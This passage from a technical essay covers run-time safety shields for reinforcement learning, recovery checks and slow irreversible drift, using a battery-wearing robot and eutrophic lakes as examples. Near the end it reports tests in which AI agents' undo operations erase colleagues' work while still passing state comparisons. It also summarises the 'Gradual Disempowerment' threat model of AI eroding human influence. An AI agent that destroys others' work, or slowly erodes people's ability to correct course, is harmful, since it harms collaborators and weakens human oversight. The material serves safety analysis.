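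**The whole path must avoid forbidden states.** If the check covered only whether the simulation ends in the invariant set, the backup could drive through an obstacle on the way.

Bastani tested the shield on the cart and pole. The cart had to move right without letting the pole tilt more than 0.15 radians. To find an invariant set, he used a standard method that proves inequalities between polynomials. The cart's equations are not polynomials, so he replaced them with close approximations. As he acknowledges, the formal guarantee does not cover this case.

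With N = 100, the pole stayed within its limit throughout. It also stayed within its limit when the backup could stabilise the pole but not bring it back from outside the invariant set, which amounts to N = 0. In that case the cart made little progress because it could never leave the set. The learned controller alone was equally safe in runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, but almost always failed in runs of 1,000 steps. Both shielded versions remained safe in the longer runs.

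A backup that can only stop the system can keep it safe but prevent it from finishing its task. For example, a robot may halt in front of an obstacle it could have driven around. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) adds a planner that takes over when the shield rejects an action. The planner searches for a path towards the goal that passes only through recoverable states. Across 13 benchmarks, this shield intervened 76 per cent less often than the original version, and the system received 29 per cent more reward.

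### When the model is uncertain

The simple check does not work when disturbances are random, because each simulation of the same action ends differently. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, simulate many recoveries and draw a box around the states reached at each step. The action is acceptable if every box avoids the forbidden states and the last one lies in the invariant set. This guarantee is probabilistic, and making it strong takes many simulations. Before every action, the shield has to simulate about 46,000 recoveries without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that a recovery has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing.

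*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids the simulations and doesn't require the system's behaviour to be known in advance. It learns the behaviour with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and estimates how wrong the prediction might be. The shield calculates how this uncertainty grows over N steps of the backup controller, which gives an ellipsoid of likely states for each step. The learned controller may act if all the ellipsoids avoid the forbidden states and the last one lies in the invariant set. The user still has to supply the backup controller and its invariant set.

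The induction is the same as Bastani's, except that each step carries a small risk and the proof adds these risks up. For an episode of 200 steps with a risk of one in 10,000 at each step, the total is at most 2 per cent. (The paper sometimes gives the risk per step as one in 100,000, but its published bounds mostly fit one in 10,000.)

N does not appear in this sum, and Goodall and Belardinelli state that it has no effect on the safety proof. But N affects how often the shield intervenes, because a small N gives the backup less time to reach the invariant set. Beyond a certain value, increasing N has little effect on the interventions but still makes each check slower. In their test on the cart and pole, raising N from 5 to 100 increased the time for one check from 0.75 to 6.5 seconds.

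The claim about N holds for the switching argument, but not quite for the calculation that supplies the risks. That calculation bounds the chance that the system is outside the ellipsoid at any one step. A recovery passes through up to N + 1 ellipsoids, so the chance of leaving at least one can be up to N + 1 times as large. The ellipsoids are also too small. A margin of 3.82 standard deviations covers about 99.99 per cent of cases for a single variable, but an ellipsoid of that size covers only about 99.4 per cent for the cart and pole, whose state has four variables. The proof therefore does not support safety bounds as high as the published ones.

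The tests went well. The table compares the Gaussian-process shield with the competitor that earned the most reward among those that also had no violations at the end of training, and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which keeps violations low on average without checking individual actions.

| Task | Reward, Gaussian-process shield | Reward, best violation-free competitor | Chance of a violation, CPO |
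|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, balancing | 200 | 200 | 0% |
| Cart and pole, moving | 30.7 | 65.1 | 2.0% |
| Car in a valley | 91.3 | 85.1 | 0.5% |
| Obstacle 1 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 0% |
| Obstacle 2 | 22.9 | 20.2 | 6.1% |
| Obstacle 3 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 10.0% |
| Obstacle 4 | 15.5 | 11.3 | 7.6% |
| Road, one dimension | 23.0 | 22.8 | 2.6% |
| Road, two dimensions | 23.9 | 24.0 | 3.1% |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.4% |

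The Gaussian-process shield had no violations on any task after training. It earned the highest reward among the violation-free methods on five tasks and tied on two, though some of the differences are much smaller than the variation between the five training runs. The competitors included the shields of Bastani and of Banerjee and colleagues, which were tested on an easier problem, with the exact equations and no disturbances or sensor noise.

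Violations occurred early in training, before there was enough data to estimate the model's errors reliably. The proof assumes reliable error estimates, so it doesn't cover this period. The method also begins by collecting data from random actions, before there is a model to check them with. Training a real machine this way therefore requires some other protection at the start.

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling, and its state has 11 variables. With N = 100, the shield intervened at every step because the invariant set was so small that nearly every state looked unrecoverable. The robot earned one point per step for staying upright, but its learned controller never acted, so the perfect safety record was due entirely to the backup.

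Goodall and Belardinelli had no proof even for that small set. They tested each candidate set with 256 random simulations, and 256 successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of about 1 per cent. They conclude that finding large enough invariant sets for such machines remains an open problem.

*RECREG* (2026), by the same researchers, removes the need for a ready-made backup by training one to minimise the probability of a violation. The task controller may act only if the backup would keep this probability below a threshold afterwards. The guarantee holds from the start of training only if the system's exact transition probabilities are known. Otherwise, it depends on how well the method has estimated either those probabilities or the risk.

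### Forward prediction instead of a solver

These shields test recoverability by predicting what one backup controller would do from one state, either by simulating it or by calculating how uncertainty spreads. None of them uses an SMT solver for this test. A failed check therefore means only that the shield could not show that this backup works. Another recovery may exist, and a solver that searched over all possible actions might find it.

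Such a search would be simpler than the recovery queries at design time. The current state is known, so the solver doesn't have to look for a bad state and rule out every recovery from it. It only has to find one sequence of actions that reaches S, which is an ordinary bounded model checking problem without a "for all". However, the solver's running time is unpredictable, unlike that of a simulation of N steps. If disturbances can occur during the recovery, the query also needs a "for all" again.

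A solver is easier to use before the system starts, to check the invariant set on which every shield depends. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes that shields of this kind need a description of the safe states to plan with. If G is the proposed invariant set and C is the backup controller, the query is

∃s ∃d [ G(s) ∧ ¬G( f(s, C(s), d) ) ]

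where d ranges over the permitted disturbances. This is the one-step test for invariants from earlier, with the backup choosing the action. If G fails it, the solver returns a state in G and a disturbance that pushes the system out, which 256 random simulations could easily miss.

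## Slow irreversible drift that passes every check

If a recovery check covers every reachable state and every state outside S counts as bad, a pass means the system can always get back to S. If S also requires everything that matters, the system can never permanently lose any of it.

Drift is gradual, irreversible loss that no single recovery check detects. It can pass every check only in one of four ways. S or the model may omit the eroding quantity, or the search may end before the loss appears. S may compare the system with its own recent past, so the standard falls as the system degrades. Each recovery may also leave a residue too small for S to exclude, and these residues add up over many recoveries.

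### A robot whose battery wears out

So far, the charging robot's battery has always held 20 units. In this version, its capacity c starts at 20 and falls by 1 with every hundredth recharge. The dock fills the battery to c, and the robot still moves outward only if b ≥ x + 2. Its work site is 8 metres from the dock. To take the last step there, from x = 7, it needs 9 units of charge. It has already used 7, so it needs a capacity of at least 16.

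| Capacity | Earliest step | Furthest distance, and longest recovery | Combinations of x and b it can reach | Reaches the work site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 56 | yes |
| 18 | 400 | 9 | 46 | yes |
| 16 | 800 | 8 | 37 | yes |
| 15 | 1,000 | 7 | 29 | no |
| 10 | 2,000 | 5 | 16 | no |
| 1 | 3,800 | 0 | 1 | no |

The earliest steps apply if the robot only ever drives one metre out and back. If it drives to the work site every time, its capacity falls to 15 at step 8,000.

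If S is x = 0, the check passes at every capacity with k = 10. A run-time shield would also approve every move, since the robot can still get home after each one. The longest recovery shortens from 10 steps to 7 by the time the robot can no longer do its job. At capacity 1 the robot can't leave the dock, and the check passes with k = 0.

Recovery time is therefore an unreliable sign of drift. In some systems it increases instead. According to *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States*, the classical theory predicts that a lake recovers more slowly from a disturbance as it approaches a tipping point.

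### When S or the model leaves something out

The robot's model contains the capacity c, but S doesn't include it. People often write S with one kind of accident in mind, here a robot stranded away from its dock, and leave out what the system needs to do its job. A variable that changes in only one direction and doesn't appear in S is a sign of this mistake. The fix is to add the job's requirement, so that S becomes x = 0 and c ≥ 16. The check then fails for every k, because no sequence of moves raises the capacity.

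If the model has no variable for capacity, no query can reveal the problem. Suppose the robot plans its trips with the old model, in which the dock always restores 20 units. Work trips use 16 units, so they succeed until the 500th recharge fills the battery to only 15. On the next trip, the robot stops one metre from its dock. A robot that drives out to x = 10 runs out of charge much sooner, on its first such trip after the 100th recharge.

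Slow drift shows up as a prediction error that always has the same sign. After a work trip, the model predicts 4 units of remaining charge just before the recharge. A battery with a capacity of 19 has 3 left, and one with a capacity of 18 has 2. Measurement noise would sometimes give a reading above the prediction. If the error keeps the same sign and grows, the engineer should look for a missing variable and add it to the model.

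### Lakes that do not clear when the phosphorus falls

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands shows how much can depend on the missing variables. Sewage and farm runoff brought in phosphorus, which feeds algae, and by the early 1970s the lake had changed from clear water with underwater plants to murky water. In 1979, managers cut the inflow of phosphorus from more than 3 grams per square metre per year to about 1. Chlorophyll, a measure of algae, soon fell from peaks above 200 micrograms per litre to about 50. But the water stayed murky, and the whole lake did not become clear until 1996, 17 years after the cut.

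In *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007) report that plants disappeared when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre but returned only when it was below 0.10. This difference between the thresholds for loss and recovery is called hysteresis. Wind and bream, a bottom-feeding fish, kept the plants from spreading by stirring up sediment and making the water murky. Phosphorus stored in the lake bed was not the main cause of the delay. After commercial fishing had reduced the bream from about 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare, plants spread into deeper water and mussels returned, which helped to filter the water. Ibelings and colleagues note that field data alone can't prove cause and effect.

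A recovery check with S defined by algae would have reported success years too early. A check that predicted clear water as soon as phosphorus fell below 0.20 would also have been wrong, because its model left out bream and sediment.

Other slow variables lie outside the lake. UW–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* (2005) describes a model of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin by the lake scientist Stephen Carpenter. People took about 60 years to overload such lakes, but recovery may take 1,000 years because phosphorus stored in the surrounding soil will keep washing in. In an earlier study, also reported by UW–Madison, Elena Bennett calculated that the soil alone would take more than 260 years to return to its 1974 phosphorus level, even if farmers stopped over-fertilising at once.

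Most lakes do much better than this. Jeppesen and colleagues compared 35 lakes whose phosphorus supply had fallen. According to *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes*, most of them reached a new steady state within 10 to 15 years, and phosphorus from their own sediment seems to have been the main cause of the delay.

Researchers also disagree about how often lakes have two stable states. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, analysed 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States. If lakes had two stable states, averaging over several years should separate them into clear and murky groups. Instead, the averages fell closer to a single line, with phosphorus explaining about 70 per cent of the variation in chlorophyll in single years and 83 per cent in five-year averages. Krueger,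 Halder and colleagues (2026), in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, still count shallow lakes among the best-documented candidates for two stable states, but also list the opposing evidence.

This is a serious objection to treating hysteresis as the normal case. It is less of a problem for Lake Veluwe, where chlorophyll fell with phosphorus and stirred-up sediment kept the water murky. It also doesn't affect the point about soil, because if algae simply follow nutrients, a lake whose surroundings leak phosphorus for centuries will have too many algae for just as long.

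### Safe today but certain to leave

Viability theory, a branch of mathematics, studies whether a system can be kept within given limits. Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, applies it to a lake with phosphorus P and yearly input L:

dP/dt = L − bP + P⁸ / (1 + P⁸)

The lake loses a share b of its phosphorus, and the last term is phosphorus that returns from the sediment. The safe set requires P ≤ 0.5 to keep the lake clear, and L between 0.1 and 1 to keep farming profitable and legal. L can change by at most 0.1 per unit of time.

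The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy keeps the system in the safe set throughout the period of interest. It can be much smaller than the safe set. For example, a lake with P = 0.45 and L = 1 is within all the limits, but P will pass 0.5 almost immediately, however quickly the farmers cut back. A recovery check that targets the safe set would count this lake as recovered in zero steps. Targeting the kernel instead avoids this mistake. Run-time shields need an invariant set for a similar reason.

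For states outside the kernel, Martin computes the time of crisis, the shortest total time the system can spend outside the safe set. It is infinite if the system can't return by the end of the period, which is 50 time units in the examples. With b = 0.8, the lake described above returns once the farmers have reduced L to 0.1, but with b = 0.4 it never does.

Martin leaves out phosphorus in mud and soil for simplicity, but acknowledges that these slow variables matter over long periods. In the equation with b = 0.8, a very murky lake clears only if the total input falls below about 0.14. The farmers' minimum of 0.1 meets this limit, but if the soil has stored enough phosphorus to leak another 0.05 per year, the total is 0.15 and P stays at about 1.3. A model without soil would keep predicting recovery as the leak grew from zero to 0.05.

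### When the search ends before the loss

Even with the right S and model, an unrolled search can stop too soon. With S as x = 0 and c ≥ 16, the robot's capacity first falls to 15 at step 1,000. The check can find the problem at step 999, when the robot can be one metre from the dock after 499 recharges. Its capacity is still 16, but it can't return to the dock without the 500th recharge, which lowers its capacity to 15. With k = 10, the check passes at every search depth up to n = 998. At n = 999, it fails for every k.

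A variable that is still reaching new values at depth n is a warning sign. At n = 500, the robot can have recharged 250 times, and every two further steps allow one more recharge. A query without a "for all" can check whether the last step can produce a value that no shorter run has produced.

Starting the check from all capacities finds the failure without any unrolling of the outer part:

∃x ∃b ∃c [ 0 ≤ x ≤ b ∧ x + b ≤ c ∧ 1 ≤ c ≤ 20 ∧ ¬S ∧ no recovery within k steps ]

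The solver can immediately return x = 0, b = 15 and c = 15. If technicians always replace the battery after 400 recharges, this is a false alarm, because the capacity never falls below 16. The engineer can add the replacement to the model, prove the invariant c ≥ 16 and put it in the query.

### A baseline that moves

Suppose the technicians measure the battery after every 100 recharges, and S requires the robot to be at its dock with a capacity no more than one unit below the previous measurement. The robot meets this requirement each time, but after five measurements it has lost a quarter of its capacity and can't reach the work site.

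Definitions like "no worse than last month" are common because engineers can write them without deciding what is good enough. To expose the drift, the engineer can compare the current state with the first measurement as well as the latest one. The remedy is a fixed threshold from the task, such as the capacity of 16 that the work site requires.

Saved states in software can move a baseline in the same way. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes an AI agent that saves an approved document as checkpoint A, then saves a further edit as checkpoint B, which fails a required check. If a later tool call fails, a program that restores the newest checkpoint returns to B. The program restores B exactly, and the agent may even repair the document afterwards, so testing for either would not reveal that B was a bad starting point. Zhang and Liu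 therefore distinguish the newest saved state from the newest one that current evidence and rules support. This stops a rejected version from becoming the baseline, but it would not stop a slow decline if the rules compared each version only with the one before.

### What each recovery leaves behind

A system can return to S after every disturbance and still be a little worse off each time. The lake illustrates this with a version of the equation that advances in whole steps, as in *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques*:

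Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ − bXₜ + Xₜ⁸ / (1 + Xₜ⁸) + aₜ

X is the phosphorus in the lake and a is the input from people. With b = 0.4 and no further input, the lake clears if X is below about 0.94 but never clears if X is higher. A single pulse of 0.4 into a clean lake looks harmless, since it is less than half the threshold and only 0.24 remains one step later. The effect of repeated pulses depends on the time between them.

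| Pulses of 0.4 | Phosphorus just after each pulse |
|---|---|
| every third step | levels off at about 0.51 |
| every second step | levels off at about 0.66 |
| every step | 0.40, 0.64, 0.81, 1.05, and the lake never clears |

*Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* (2018) relates this pattern to two familiar measures. The relevant measure for very rare pulses is the distance to the threshold, here 0.94. For nearly continuous pulses, it is the distance to the steady input at which the clear state disappears, about 0.23 per step for this lake. Pulses of 0.4 every second step average 0.2 per step, just below that limit.

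A check that tests one pulse in a clean lake misses the build-up. Starting from the worst state in S avoids this. If S is X ≤ 0.5, a pulse takes the lake from 0.5 to about 0.70, and one quiet step brings it down to 0.48. The lake is back in S before the next pulse, so the same argument applies to every later one, and pulses every second step are safe indefinitely. Huang and colleagues similarly require every recovery from faults to end in a state that can withstand the next group of faults.

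### Undoing an AI agent's changes

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested how completely common undo methods restore files, databases and Git repositories. They ran scripted tests on small local examples, using tools that AI agents use. In some tests, a colleague made a legitimate change between the agent's action and the undo.

| Undo | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete a newly created table in an SQLite database | complete for a plain table, but a table with automatic numbering leaves an empty internal table behind |
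| Delete the table after a colleague has added a row | the colleague's row is gone, and the database matches its original state |
| Restore a saved copy of a file after a colleague's edit | the colleague's edit is gone |
| Undo an ordinary Git commit | complete |
| Undo a Git commit that completed a merge | the files return, but the record that a merge was in progress does not |
| Undo "the last commit" after a colleague's commit | the colleague's commit leaves the branch, and the agent's commit stays |

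The deleted row matters most for a recovery check. If S means "the same as before the agent acted", the undo passes even though it destroys someone's work. Legitimate changes had been made since then, so the old state was no longer the right target. Waghmare and Sufi recommend testing separately whether the unwanted change is gone and whether later work survives.

Safer methods either passed both tests or stopped without changing the file. A three-way merge compares the original, the agent's version and the current file. When the colleague had edited a different paragraph, the merge removed only the agent's edit in all four test files. When the colleague and the agent had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. A simpler guard blocked the restore of any file that had changed since the agent's edit.

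None of these experiments repeated an undo many times, so they demonstrate residues but not drift. Some residues wouldn't accumulate even with repetition. SQLite, for example, keeps one internal numbering table per database, however many tables an agent creates and deletes. But lost work does accumulate, and an agent that restores old copies hundreds of times a day could destroy a lot of work while passing every comparison with the starting state.

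### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could cause this kind of drift across whole societies without any AI system seizing power. Ammann, who now directs the Safeguarded AI programme, co-wrote the paper.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well today partly because people steer them, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century. If AI does most of the work, this need disappears, and people lose much of their influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. They also argue that companies and governments that keep people in charge lose out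 to competitors that do not.

Attempts to correct one system can weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

Applied to a recovery check, the claim is that the usual S omits the quantity that is eroding. Growth, crime rates and public services could all improve while people's ability to change course declines. The worn robot can still get home, but this drift would destroy the means of recovery, because strikes, votes and protests work partly because others need the people who take part.

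Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that the argument includes only feedback that makes things worse. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and in the past they have often redirected new technologies. A model that leaves out this resistance will predict a smooth decline whether or not one is likely. Jedlička expects that anticipation of what is coming will set off serious conflict well before AI reaches its full capabilities, and so sees many more possible futures.

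The criticism is fair about the lack of a mechanism for successful resistance, but it goes too far in describing the feedback as exclusively harmful. Kulveit and colleagues do consider regulation, redistribution and cultural opposition, and argue that each can backfire. The historical examples are also less reassuring than they seem, because the people who resisted earlier technologies could still withhold their labour. The outcome depends on whether influence would erode faster than opposition would grow, and neither paper estimates either rate. Evidence that strikes or elections were losing their effect on decisions would support the claim of drift better than any figure for growth.

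### A procedure for finding drift

An engineer who has a model can look for drift in four steps.

1. **List the quantities that only fall or only rise.** For a variable c in the model, two one-step queries are enough:

   ∃s ∃s′ [ Inv(s) ∧ T(s, s′) ∧ c′ > c ]

   ∃s ∃s′ [ Inv(s) ∧ T(s, s′) ∧ c′ < c ]

If the first is unsatisfiable and the second is satisfiable, c can fall but never rise. For quantities outside the model, the engineer has to ask the people who maintain the system about wear, supplies that nobody refills and damage that nobody repairs. For AI agents, the list should also include disclosed information. Waghmare and Sufi classify disclosure as irreversible, since deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it.

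2. **Fix an absolute baseline.** Each quantity on the list needs a limit that comes from the system's purpose, and S should include it. If nobody can say what the limit is, the original value is a better baseline than the latest one.

3. **Set a budget for losses.** Let loss(s) be the total lost so far. A recovery then has to reach S within k steps and satisfy loss(sⱼ) − loss(s₀) ≤ δ, where δ is the most that one recovery may cost. If the system can afford to lose B in total and loses nothing between recoveries, the guarantee covers at least B/δ recoveries, rounded down. For the robot, each return costs one recharge and B is 499, so the technicians must replace the battery before the 500th. Badr and Al Maruf's condition for several subsystems also divides up a shared margin, but there the controllers restore the margin between rounds of attacks. Nothing restores a worn battery, so the guarantee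 needs an expiry date.

4. **Track how the recoverable set shrinks.** Whenever someone measures the slow quantities, the engineer should rerun the check with the new values and record how far the recoverable set extends. The share of reachable states that can recover is no use for this, because it stays at 100 per cent for the robot while the number of states falls from 56 to 29.

The tank with a drain shows why the boundary is worth recording. With a drain that removes 3 cubic metres per step and k = 3, the tank can recover from any level up to 11, and a storm can fill it to 10. If dirt reduces the drain to 2.7 cubic metres per step, the boundary falls to 10.1 and the check still passes. At 2.6, the boundary is 9.8 and the check fails. Operators who record the boundary can see the fall from 11 to 10.1, which a list of passes would not show, and clean the drain before the check fails.

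When no good model exists, statistical warning signs are a weaker substitute. Krueger and colleagues describe a whole-lake experiment in which variance rose and recovery from disturbances slowed more than a year before the lake finished changing state. In another experiment, researchers stopped adding nutrients once such indicators crossed preset limits, and a developing algal bloom reversed. But in five well-documented shifts in natural lakes, the indicators often disagreed, so a manager watching only one could easily have missed the change.
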